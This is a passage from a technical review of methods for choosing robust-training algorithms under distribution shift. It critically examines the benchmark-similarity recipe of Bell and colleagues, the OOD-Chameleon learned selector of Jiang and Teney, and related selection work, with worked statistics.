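| Worst-class accuracy | None | Failures affect whole classes, not groups hidden within them |
| Left-out source domain | Domain labels, preferably for many domains | The target differs from the source domains as they differ from each other |
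| Source accuracy with a deduction for variation | Domain labels | Unreliable features already vary in the source, and the deduction is large enough |
| Worst-group accuracy | Attribute labels | The recorded groups include those that matter in the target |
| Importance-weighted accuracy | Unlabelled target inputs | Covariate shift, with similar inputs in the source |
| Average thresholded confidence | Unlabelled target inputs | Low confidence remains as common as errors |
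| Agreement on the line | Unlabelled target inputs and several models | Source and target accuracies lie on a line |
| Target accuracy | Labelled target examples | Enough labels to separate the candidates |

With every rule except the last, the developer has to know which validation method suits the shift instead of which algorithm does. If she can't decide whether to train with IRM because she doesn't know which correlations will break, she can't tell whether to trust source validation either. Choosing a validation method can still be easier than choosing an algorithm. Worst-group accuracy, for example, requires her to name the attributes that might change but not to predict how they will change.

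A few target labels can be enough to choose between very different models, especially if she labels the examples on which they disagree. The colour and shape models disagree on 70% of the target drawings, and the shape model is right on 96% of those, so ten labels would almost certainly be enough. She needs far more labels when the models have similar accuracy. If two models differ by 2 points in accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a tenth of the examples, she needs to label about 1,000 randomly chosen examples to estimate the difference with a standard error of one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran into this problem when they tried to restrict the size of the target validation set, and gave up because the results varied too much.

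## Can the most similar benchmark guide the choice?

Instead of comparing algorithms herself, a developer could find the benchmark most similar to her data and use the method that did best there. A benchmark here means a dataset with a fixed metric for ranking methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) turn this idea into a procedure in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They tested 22 methods on nine datasets from Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench collection and on two datasets of their own. They measured worst-group accuracy and gave all methods access to attribute labels.

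### How much the benchmarks disagree

Her choice of benchmark matters because published rankings differ. Yang and colleagues list worst-group accuracy (%) for 19 algorithms with attribute labels available, and the table shows six of them.

| Algorithm | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | 23.7 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 42.7 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 41.9 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 87.2 | 43.3 |
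| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 37.8 |
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 37.6 |

DFR was the best of the 19 methods on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Across all 19, scores on Waterbirds have a correlation of about 0.4 with scores on CelebA and about −0.15 with scores on NICO++. Without DFR, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ rises to about +0.2.

DFR's failure on NICO++ is too large to be noise, as its overall accuracy there was also 9 points below ERM's. A plausible reason is that DFR has little balanced data for retraining the last layer, because NICO++ has 360 groups (60 classes in six contexts) and at least one has no training images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) treats it as established that such retraining fails when the rare groups are missing. The result also depends on the network, since DFR matched ERM at 40% on NICO++ in a separate experiment by Yang and colleagues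 that used pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet.

The two datasets also contain different kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues classify NICO++ under attribute imbalance, class imbalance and unseen attribute values, but not under spurious correlation. If the best algorithm depends on the shift, some of the disagreement is therefore expected.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks should not guide the choice at all. They set three requirements:

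- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** The methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

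Testing convergent validity requires a measure of how similar benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. This depends on the strength of the correlation and on how easily the network can recognise the attribute and the label. Mutual information between the attribute and the label measures only the strength. Replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise would leave it unchanged, even though a network could no longer use the backgrounds.

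Their alternative is

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ],

where X and Y are the test inputs and labels of the worst group. M_ERM is a network trained in the ordinary way, and M_RW is the same network trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Suppose the reweighted network typically gives the correct label a probability of 60% in the worst group, and the ordinary one 20%. Then K is log 3, or about 1.1, if it is an average per example, as the small reported values suggest. K is zero if reweighting makes no difference and negative if it makes the predictions worse.

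K behaved as intended in most checks. It rose with a stronger correlation or added noise in the birds, and fell with added noise in the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same K as the original. Using GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97.

For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues then fit a line to see how quickly its agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall means higher convergent validity.

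| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | GroupDRO |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Resampling |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 | GroupDRO |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | GroupDRO |
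| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 | Reweighting |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | Class-balanced loss |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Animals vs. Plants is a control built from photographs from Asia and Europe in which the region is too hard to recognise to be a useful shortcut. The paper treats the other benchmarks as valid, including NICO++, which has a K of −0.47.

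Two of these verdicts are weaker than they look. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels in SubpopBench, so its "groups" are its classes, and similar accuracy on every class doesn't show that networks ignore the backgrounds. MultiNLI's score must come mostly from comparisons with image benchmarks, since CivilComments is the only other text benchmark, but the paper says that K values from a text network can't be compared with those from an image network.

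CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO had high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. A developer who wants one method for all shifts could start with one of these.

### The recipe and how well it did

For a developer with a particular dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Train an ordinary and a reweighted network on the new dataset.
2. Compute K on the worst group.
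3. Find the valid benchmark with the closest K.
4. Use the method that did best on that benchmark.

This approach was tested on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task was to recognise 42 kinds of object, and the attribute was region. K was low, and the closest valid benchmark was NICO++. The best method there was focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly. On Dollar Street, focal loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.3%, about half a percentage point more than resampling or GroupDRO.

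Focal loss may have come first on NICO++ by luck. It scored 37.78%, against 35.56% for resampling and 33.33% for GroupDRO. Three runs would produce exactly these averages if each run scored either 33.33% or 40%, which in a group of 15 test images is the difference between five and six correct answers. In earlier results from Yang and colleagues, focal loss did slightly worse than ERM on NICO++.

Bell and colleagues also treated seven of the benchmarks as new datasets and matched each one to the most similar of the others. They compared this with two fixed choices: GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The averages in the last row are not from the paper.

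| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Recommended method | Recipe | Always resampling | Always GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.4 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST | LISA | 72.3 | 80.0 | 75.9 |
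| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| Average | | | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.5 |

The recipe did best on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++, and the paper presents this as support for choosing by similarity. But on average the recipe did slightly worse than always resampling. Against resampling, it won on five datasets, lost on two and tied on one. If the two approaches were equally good, the recipe would win at least five of seven untied comparisons about 23% of the time.

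The average depends heavily on MetaShift, where the recipe lost by 7.7 points. Without MetaShift, the recipe leads resampling by half a point. The comparison may also slightly favour resampling, because resampling's average over the valid benchmarks apparently included the datasets it was then tested on, and it was the best method on MetaShift.

No selection rule could have gained much over always resampling on the seven datasets other than Dollar Street. Oracle selection, which picks the best method for each dataset, would have averaged 75.6%, only 1.3 points more.

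### What the developer must be able to measure

The recipe requires attribute labels on the training data to reweight the groups, and on held-out data to find the worst group and compute K. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of the attribute labels, K became a weaker indicator of the spurious correlation. K also can't reflect a correlation with an attribute that nobody recorded.

She doesn't need data from the target if every group occurs in the source, because she can compute K on held-out source examples. But she could also train several methods and use the labels on those examples to compare their worst-group accuracy directly. The recipe saves computation. Trying 22 methods with 16 hyperparameter settings each takes 352 training runs, whereas the recipe takes 18, two to compute K and 16 to tune the recommended method. Trying only the four methods that did consistently well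 would take 64 runs, and would test them on her own data.

A low K is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that ordinary training already works well for every group or that some group does badly for a reason that reweighting can't fix. NICO++ is an example of the second case, with a negative K and a worst-group accuracy below 40%. Bell and colleagues similarly question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce the differences between regions in Dollar Street.

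Datasets with similar K can differ in other ways that matter for the choice. In CelebA, for example, the correlation is one-sided. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes that blond and non-blond women are equally represented, while blond men are much rarer than other men. In Waterbirds, both kinds of bird have a rare background. K doesn't capture this difference because it summarises only the worst group.

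### Too few benchmarks to match against

The recipe always relies on the closest benchmark, however far away it is. MetaShift (K = 0.18) is almost equally far from its two closest valid benchmarks, Coloured MNIST (0.80) and NICO++ (−0.47). Coloured MNIST is slightly closer, so the recipe recommended LISA, which led to the recipe's worst result. However, distance alone doesn't predict failure, since the recipe did well on CelebA, which is even further from its closest match.

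The recipe can draw on only seven valid image benchmarks, and three of them (Waterbirds, Citybirds and CheXpert) have almost the same K. CivilComments is the only valid text benchmark, so the recipe would lead to GroupDRO for every text dataset, and there is no valid benchmark for tables. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) likewise notes that existing benchmarks cover a limited number of spurious correlations and tasks. There are other benchmarks that Bell and colleagues did not use. *Spawrious*, by Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, offers six image datasets at three levels of difficulty, half of them with correlations between groups of classes and groups of attributes. But adding a benchmark to the recipe means running all the candidate methods on it first.

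Advice based on one benchmark's winner is also unstable. When Bell and colleagues reran the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the winner changed on five of seven benchmarks, including Waterbirds, where LISA replaced DFR. Yang and colleagues chose hyperparameters for these results using test data, whereas Bell and colleagues used validation data. A developer whose dataset resembles Waterbirds would still get different advice from the two studies.

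Research on other problems has also found unstable rankings. In anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual examples, *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) reports that most algorithms rank first under some experimental conditions. Using more datasets made the rankings steadier, up to a point. This suggests averaging results over several similar benchmarks instead of relying on one, but there are hardly enough similar benchmarks to do so. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that the ranking of models can reverse even between different test questions about the same topic, so the method that does best on a similar-looking benchmark may still be the wrong choice.

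Nobody seems to have tested the recipe independently so far, and researchers still use the benchmarks that its authors criticised. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for instance, evaluates a new method on MultiNLI and CelebA, among others. Bell and colleagues consider MultiNLI unsuitable for this purpose, and they oppose using CelebA because it assigns people a binary gender based on their appearance. Stricter standards would leave even fewer benchmarks to match against. Jiang and Teney train a predictor on many datasets instead of searching for a single closest match.

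## Can a program learn to choose the algorithm?

A program can learn to choose an algorithm for each dataset and get better results than using the same one for every dataset, at least when the datasets are built in the same way as the ones it learned from. Jiang and Teney showed this with OOD-Chameleon (2024 preprint, revised for ICML 2025), which takes a short description of a training set and recommends one of five algorithms before the developer has trained any of them. On datasets made from CelebA's portraits, the algorithms it chose had an average worst-group error of 47.7%, compared with 49.8% for the best fixed choice and 44.9% for oracle selection.

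OOD-Chameleon uses whole datasets as training examples, as an ordinary classifier uses images. Jiang and Teney build hundreds of datasets with known shifts, train all five algorithms on each, and record the worst-group errors. They train a small neural network, the selector, to predict from a dataset's descriptor which algorithms did well. To get a prediction for a new dataset, the developer only has to compute its descriptor.

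### Describing a training set with five numbers

Each dataset has two classes and an attribute with two values, which makes four groups. In the hospital example, let n₁ be the number of pneumonia patients from hospital A, n₂ the healthy patients from A, n₃ the pneumonia patients from B, n₄ the healthy patients from B, and n the total. Three numbers measure the shifts:

- **Spurious correlation**, d_sc = (n₁ + n₄)/n, is the share of scans that follow the pairing of pneumonia with A and health with B.
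- **Label shift**, d_ls = (n₁ + n₃)/n, is the share of scans with pneumonia.
- **Covariate shift**, d_cs = (n₁ + n₂)/n, is the share of scans from A, so it measures attribute imbalance.

A value of 0.5 means balance, and the shift gets stronger as the value approaches 0 or 1. The 10,000 invented scans have the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.18.

To build a dataset, Jiang and Teney choose the three degrees and the size, then solve for the groups. The first group is

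n₁ = n(d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1)/2,

and the others follow by subtraction. For 1,000 images with degrees of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, n₁ is 450. Half of the images have the first attribute value, so n₂ is 50. Half have the first label, so n₃ is also 50, and the remaining 450 images make up n₄. Jiang and Teney draw these numbers of images from the groups of an existing collection. The test set is half as large as the training set and has equal groups, so here it has 125 images in each.

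Some combinations of degrees are impossible. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the formula gives −150 images in the second group. If 90% of the scans show pneumonia and 90% follow the pairing, at least 80% must be pneumonia patients from A, so A can't supply only half of the scans. The possible combinations form a tetrahedron that fills a third of the cube of all combinations, so strong shifts of two kinds largely determine the third.

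The fourth number in the descriptor is the size of the training set. The fifth is the availability of the attribute, which measures how easily a network can recognise it compared with the label. Jiang and Teney pass the images through a pretrained network and estimate availability as

r = Σ_y d_y / Σ_a d_a,

where d_y is the average distance of the images in class y from the centre of that class, and d_a is the same for attribute value a. If the distances are 12 for both classes and 8 for both hospitals, r is 1.5. Scans from the same hospital are then more alike than scans with the same diagnosis, so a network can easily pick up the hospital.

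For the CelebA experiments in the ICML version, Jiang and Teney combined three dataset sizes (200, 500 and 1,000 images), four pairs of label and attribute, and 60 sets of degrees to make 720 datasets. In one pair, the label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open and the attribute is whether they wear lipstick. Half of the sets of degrees mix all three shifts, and the other half vary one shift at a time. Jiang and Teney trained the selector on four fifths of the datasets and tested it on the rest.

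### Turning test errors into a recommendation

The five candidates are ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment. Jiang and Teney chose them because they need little tuning and represent different approaches. Most of the experiments use linear probing, in which a pretrained network stays fixed and each algorithm trains only a linear classifier on the network's features. The networks are ResNet18, a small image classifier, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

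An algorithm counts as suitable for a dataset if its worst-group error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest among the algorithms. Suppose the errors are 58% for ERM, 50% for GroupDRO, 51% for oversampling, 47% for undersampling and 54% for logit adjustment. The cut-off is 52%, so GroupDRO, oversampling and undersampling are suitable, and the selector should output (0, 1, 1, 1, 0).

The selector gives each algorithm m a probability pₘ of being suitable. With Yₘ equal to 1 for suitable algorithms and 0 for the others, training minimises the binary cross-entropy

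−Σₘ [Yₘ log pₘ + (1 − Yₘ) log(1 − pₘ)].

If the probabilities in the example are 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is about 1.89. The selector would recommend undersampling because it has the highest probability.

The threshold keeps the selector from learning tiny differences between algorithms that are probably noise. On CelebA with ResNet18, thresholds between 0 and 0.10 gave errors between 47.7% and 48.3%, with the lowest at 0.05, so the exact value mattered little. But the loss treats an algorithm 6 points worse than the best the same as one 40 points worse.

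Another version uses regression to predict each algorithm's error and chooses the algorithm with the lowest prediction. On the same CelebA datasets, this gave an error of 49.8%, no better than always using the best single algorithm. A third version, also tested in the 2024 preprint, predicts the winner of every pair of algorithms and recommends the one with the most predicted wins.

### How much of the gap the selector closes

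The share of the possible gain that the selector achieves is

(error of the fixed choice − error of the selector) / (error of the fixed choice − error of the oracle).

On CelebA with ResNet18, this is 2.1/4.9, or about 43%. Jiang and Teney also used the selector, without retraining it, on datasets built from other collections to test whether what it had learned applied beyond portraits. The table gives worst-group errors in per cent.

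| Test datasets | Network | Fixed choice | Selector | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet18 | 49.8 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 43% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | CLIP | 28.0 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 23% |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet18 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 21.1 | 40% |
| Coloured MNIST | CLIP | 16.0 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 15% |
| Office-Home | ResNet18 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 9% |
| Office-Home | CLIP | 14.4 | 13.5 | 11.4 | 30% |

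The selector beat the fixed choice in every row, which is good evidence that some of what it learned carries over to other images. But it always closed less than half of the gap, and some of the gains are close to the reported uncertainty. On Coloured MNIST with CLIP, for example, the gain was 0.4 points and the uncertainty in the selector's error was also 0.4.

For Coloured MNIST and Office-Home, the fixed choice is the "global best" baseline, the algorithm with the best record on the datasets used to train the selector. Another algorithm might have done better on these two collections, so the shares may be too high. The preprint's results for CelebA with ResNet18 illustrate this risk. Its global-best baseline had an error of 45.9%, but another of its tables gives 43.1% for always undersampling. The preprint's best selector, the pairwise one, had an error of 42.0% and the oracle 40.4%, so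 the selector closed 71% of the gap between the global-best baseline and the oracle, but only 41% of the gap between undersampling and the oracle.

Office-Home is the most independent of these tests because Jiang and Teney didn't set the degrees of shift themselves. For each of 100 datasets, they picked two objects and two styles at random, such as pens and knives in art and clip art, and used the images the collection contained. But the collection has only about 15,500 images of 65 objects in four styles, or about 60 for each combination, so each dataset has roughly 240 images for training and testing together.

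The choice of algorithm matters less when error is averaged over the four groups than when it is measured on the worst group. On CelebA with ResNet18, a random choice was less than 3 points worse than the oracle's perfect choice, with an average-group error of 36.6% against 33.8%. The selector had an error of 35.1% and the global-best baseline 35.7%.

### Text, fine-tuning and missing attribute labels

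Jiang and Teney repeated the procedure with 720 datasets of online comments from CivilComments and 180 datasets of sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They used BERT, a pretrained text network, both with fixed features and with fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. The selector had a lower error than every fixed choice in all four combinations of dataset source and training method. In the combination with the lowest errors, the error was 21.6% for always undersampling, 20.7% for the selector and 19.4% for the oracle, so the selector closed 41% of the gap between always undersampling and the oracle.

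In the other three settings, the selector's error was between 55.8% and 58.3%. The descriptor allows for only two classes, so random guessing would have a true error of 50% in every group. If these test sets were the same sizes as those from CelebA, noise would raise the measured worst-group error of random guessing to about 57%. The selector found the best of several methods here, but none of them produced a useful classifier for the worst group.

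Fine-tuning also changed which kind of selector did best. With a fine-tuned ResNet18 on CelebA, regression chose a suitable algorithm for 73.6% of the datasets and had a worst-group error of 34.5%. The multi-label selector chose a suitable one for 67.8% and had an error of 34.8%. The oracle's error was 32.3%. The difference between the two selectors' errors is within the uncertainty, but classification no longer had the advantage it had with linear probing. The comparison doesn't include using the same algorithm for every dataset, so it can't show that either selector was worth using.

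These fine-tuning figures are the same as in the preprint, but the linear probing figures changed in the ICML version. The preprint's datasets had up to 10,000 images instead of 1,000, so the fine-tuning and linear probing figures in the ICML version probably come from different collections of datasets. In the preprint, regression also beat the multi-label version with linear probing on ResNet18 (42.5% against 42.7%). Whether regression or the multi-label version works better seems to depend on the datasets as well as on how much of the network the developer trains.

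Computing the descriptor normally requires the attribute of every training image. Jiang and Teney tested a substitute that groups the images of each class into clusters by their features and treats the clusters as attribute values. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which the selector chose a suitable algorithm.

| Test datasets | Network | True attributes | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
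| CelebA | ResNet18 | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 78.5 | 72.0 |
| MetaShift | ResNet18 | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | CLIP | 76.7 | 72.6 |

The losses are moderate, and in one case accuracy rose. But this test apparently changed only the descriptor. A developer without attribute labels would also have to run the recommended algorithm on the inferred clusters, and GroupDRO or undersampling might do much worse with them. The clusters could also reflect, for example, the direction a person is facing instead of the attribute that matters.

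### What the selector has learned

The preprint reports the error of every algorithm and of several simpler selectors on CelebA datasets with linear probing. The first three selectors in the table use the same descriptor to solve the same multi-label problem. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ResNet18 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 58.8 | 49.9 |
| Always logit adjustment | 54.1 | 42.6 |
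| Always oversampling | 46.9 | 41.5 |
| Always GroupDRO | 46.6 | 41.3 |
| Always undersampling | 43.1 | 34.6 |
| Linear selector | 44.8 | 36.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour selector | 43.5 | 34.8 |
| Neural-network selector | 42.7 | 33.5 |
| Pairwise neural-network selector | 42.0 | 33.0 |
| Oracle selection | 40.4 | 31.8 |

Jiang and Teney conclude that the best algorithm depends on combinations of properties that a linear rule can't express, and that the selector does more than remember similar datasets. The table supports both points. It also shows that undersampling every time, with no attempt to match the algorithm to the dataset, beat both the linear and nearest-neighbour selectors.

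Like the recipe of Bell and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour selector copies the choice that worked on the most similar data. The selector had over a thousand datasets to search instead of a handful of benchmarks, and it still did slightly worse than a good fixed choice. More benchmarks may therefore not be enough to make such a recipe work.

The error also depends on the descriptor. With a simpler descriptor, made of properties such as the number of images and classes, the multi-label network had an error of 45.0% on ResNet18 and 37.2% on CLIP, again worse than always undersampling. These properties don't measure how unbalanced the groups are.

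To make the rules easier to read, Jiang and Teney trained decision trees, which reach a recommendation through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For ResNet18, the important properties were dataset size, the degree of label shift and the availability of the attribute. For CLIP, the degree of spurious correlation replaced dataset size among these properties. In the simplified tree in their conference slides, the branches separate mild from strong shifts and small from large datasets, and each of the five algorithms is the best choice in at least one case. In the preprint's experiments with pairs of algorithms, the choice between oversampling and undersampling depended most on dataset size and spurious correlation, as one would expect if undersampling fails when the rarest group has too few images.

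The easiest trees to read use only each degree's distance from 0.5, which can hide this problem. For example, 1,000 images with all three degrees at 0.65 fall into groups of 475, 175, 175 and 175. If the covariate-shift degree is 0.35 instead, the distances from 0.5 stay the same, but the groups have 325, 25, 325 and 325 images. Undersampling would keep 700 images in the first case and 100 in the second, yet the tree must give the same recommendation for both. The neural network uses the original degrees, so it can distinguish the two cases.

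### How much of the oracle's lead is luck?

Oracle selection takes the lowest of five measured errors on each dataset, so it benefits from luck in the test set. The smallest CelebA datasets have 200 training images and 100 test images, with 25 test images in each group. If the true error in a group is 45%, the measured error has a standard error of 10 points. The standard error is about 6 points for datasets with 500 training images and 4.5 points for those with 1,000.

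These figures exaggerate the noise in comparisons between algorithms, which share the same test images. An unusually hard set of images raises all five errors together and leaves their order unchanged. Only images that one algorithm gets right and another gets wrong can change the order. Suppose two equally good algorithms differ in this way on a fifth of the images. With 25 images, the difference between their measured errors then has a standard error of

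√(0.2/25) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 points, compared with 14 if each algorithm had its own test images. Sharing helps less when the algorithms do worst on different groups, because the two worst-group errors then come from different images.

A rough calculation shows how much this could inflate the oracle's lead. Assume that five algorithms are equally good, any two differ on a fifth of the images, all do worst on the same group, and each dataset has one test set. The lowest of the five errors would then average 7.4 points below the true value for the smallest datasets, 4.7 for the middle ones and 3.3 for the largest. The average over the three sizes is about 5 points, as large as the oracle's 4.9-point lead over the best fixed choice on CelebA.

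However, the algorithms are not equally good. ERM's error on these datasets was 57.8%, 8 points above that of the best fixed choice, so it would rarely have the lowest error by luck. If only two algorithms had similarly low errors, luck would account for about 2.5 points.

The selector can't benefit from this luck because it doesn't use the test images, so its lead of 2.1 points over the fixed choice is a fair estimate. A perfect choice of algorithm would therefore probably gain between 2.1 and 4.9 points over the fixed choice on these datasets. If 2.5 points of the oracle's lead are luck, the selector has closed almost 90% of the real gap instead of 43%, and better selectors would have little left to gain.

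The same noise affects the labels that the selector learns from. In a test group of 25 images, each image is worth 4 points, so the 5-point threshold treats two algorithms as equally suitable if they differ by one image but not by two. This noise may be why the selector appeared to do better on datasets larger than those it was trained on. With ResNet18, it chose a suitable algorithm for 75.0% of the datasets with up to 1,000 images, 81.7% of those with 2,000 and 80.4% of those with 3,000. Jiang and Teney interpret this as generalisation from small datasets to large ones, but larger test sets also make the labels used to score the selector more reliable.

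### What remains under a perfect choice

The 2024 preprint opens with the claim that "much of the challenge of OOD generalization lies in choosing the right algorithm". OOD generalization means staying accurate under a distribution shift. Jiang and Teney are more cautious in the abstract they published in 2025, where they describe the choice as difficult without trial and error.

Their own results fit the cautious version better. On CelebA with ResNet18, replacing ERM with the best fixed choice lowered worst-group error from 57.8% to 49.8%. The selector lowered it another 2.1 points, to 47.7%, and oracle selection would have lowered it 2.8 more, to 44.9%. That is still over three quarters of ERM's error, and the remaining share would be larger if part of the oracle's lead is luck.

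Some of the remaining error comes from how the experiment measures it. If a model had a true error of 41% in every group, the worst of its four measured errors would average about 48% on test sets of these sizes. But the correction for this applies to all the methods, so it doesn't make the choice between them more important.

The oracle can choose among only five algorithms, and a longer list might contain better ones. The current list has no invariance methods, no data augmentation and no retraining of the last layer after ordinary training. But a longer list would also make the oracle's score more likely to fall by chance. And if a new algorithm were better on most datasets, much of the gain would come from inventing it rather than from choosing an algorithm for each dataset, because a developer could use it everywhere.

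Changing the features had a larger effect than choosing well among the five algorithms. In the preprint, always undersampling with CLIP's features gave an error of 34.6%, while choosing the best algorithm every time with ResNet18's features gave 40.4%.

A bad choice can still increase the error substantially. In the preprint, a random choice had an error of 49.8% with ResNet18, 9.4 points above the oracle, and ERM was 18.4 points above it. But undersampling was only 2.7 points above it, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the worst candidates, which doesn't require a description of each dataset. Selection did better in Jiang and Teney's synthetic experiments, where the data came from normal distributions and the descriptor included their exact properties. The global-best baseline had an error of 22.7%, the multi-label selector 19.9% and the oracle 19.0%, so the selector closed about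 three quarters of the gap.

### The conditions behind these results

OOD-Chameleon always assumes a balanced target, so it does not predict which shift will occur. If a buyer's patients have the same mix as the source data, ERM might work better than the algorithm OOD-Chameleon recommends.

The descriptor covers only two classes and one attribute with two values. NICO++ has 360 groups, so it has no single pairing of label and attribute whose share could be counted. A hospital dataset with 20 scanners, three age groups and several diagnoses would also need a different description, and a selector trained on that description would need many more datasets.

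The test datasets also contain the same kinds of shift as the training datasets. The images change from portraits to cats and dogs, but Jiang and Teney built the MetaShift and Coloured MNIST datasets with the same formulas. A harder test would leave one kind of shift out of training, for example by training the selector only on label shift and attribute imbalance and testing it on spurious correlations. In the preprint, Jiang and Teney list testing on naturally shifted data as future work, such as WILDS, a collection that includes the hospital images of Camelyon17. The extra datasets in the ICML version still come from resampled collections.

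The recommendations are also specific to the training settings. With 200 or 500 images and the 512 features of ResNet18, a linear classifier can usually fit every training example. Oversampling and GroupDRO then depend heavily on regularisation, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found in their experiments, while undersampling does not. The selector may partly have learned which algorithms work best at one strength of regularisation, so a developer who tunes each algorithm could find a different ranking.

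She could also train all five algorithms herself and compare them on held-out data, since linear probes take little computation. Building the CelebA collection took about 2,900 training runs for each network, and the selector saves her at most four runs per dataset. The selector could still be more accurate than her own comparison when the rare groups are tiny. In the dataset with groups of 450, 50, 50 and 450 images, holding out a fifth gives her only 10 test images from each rare group, so the error she measures for that group has a standard error of about 16 points. Cross-validation, which tests every image once, would reduce this to about 7 points. The selector avoids the problem by using results from hundreds of other datasets. Comparing it with cross-validation on such data would be more useful than comparing it with a random choice.

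### Learned selection in neighbouring fields

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data instead of classifying them correctly. The program uses a language model to convert short written descriptions of the datasets and detectors into numbers, then predicts how well each of 11 detectors will do and chooses among them. It needs no labels from the new data or measurements of the images. Across 24 pairs of training and test data, its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other selection methods.

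The advantage over a fixed choice is less certain. Qin and colleagues made 11 comparisons, and the one with the fixed choice, the detector with the best past average, gave a p-value of 0.018. A Bonferroni correction for 11 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.0045. Seven of the p-values fall below that, but this one does not. The 24 pairs also reuse a few image collections, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated pairs would.

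One of the 11 competitors was a language model, GPT-4o mini, which picked a detector based on the descriptions, without any performance data. It picked Openmax every time. Openmax was also the best detector overall, so the language model ranked among the top three selection methods. Because its choice never varied, this ranking provides no evidence that the model could match a method to a dataset, though Qin and colleagues regard the ranking as a sign of potential. GPT-4o mini was also a small model for its time, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what current language models could do, especially if they can run experiments before they choose.

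Selectors for numerical optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function, have been tested more directly on unfamiliar problems, which is a harder test. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) reports that selectors trained on one benchmark mostly failed on others. When one algorithm was clearly the best on the training benchmark, the selector usually just learned to favour it. After training on a benchmark of drone problems, it chose the same algorithm 96% of the time. One transfer between benchmarks succeeded, and the results suggest that training on several benchmarks together works better.

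*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) left out each of 24 functions in turn, trained models on the other 23, and tested them on the missing one. In all 36 versions of the experiment, the median R² was negative, so the predictions were typically worse than always guessing the average. Methods that made the models more robust to simpler changes didn't help. This shows that success on new examples of familiar problems can be a poor guide to success on new kinds of problem, but it doesn't imply that OOD-Chameleon would fail in the same way, because optimisation problems differ from image datasets.

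A program that chooses algorithms for distribution shift can face a distribution shift of its own, between the datasets it learned from and those that developers bring to it. *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on a selector's error when the new problems come from a different distribution than the training problems. The bound applies to selectors that also receive a description of each algorithm. One part of it grows with the ¾ power of the chi-square distance between the two distributions, so doubling the distance multiplies that part by about 1.7. Under the usual definition, the distance is infinite if the new problems include a kind that never occurred in training, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues advise against large selector models when the difference between the distributions is big.

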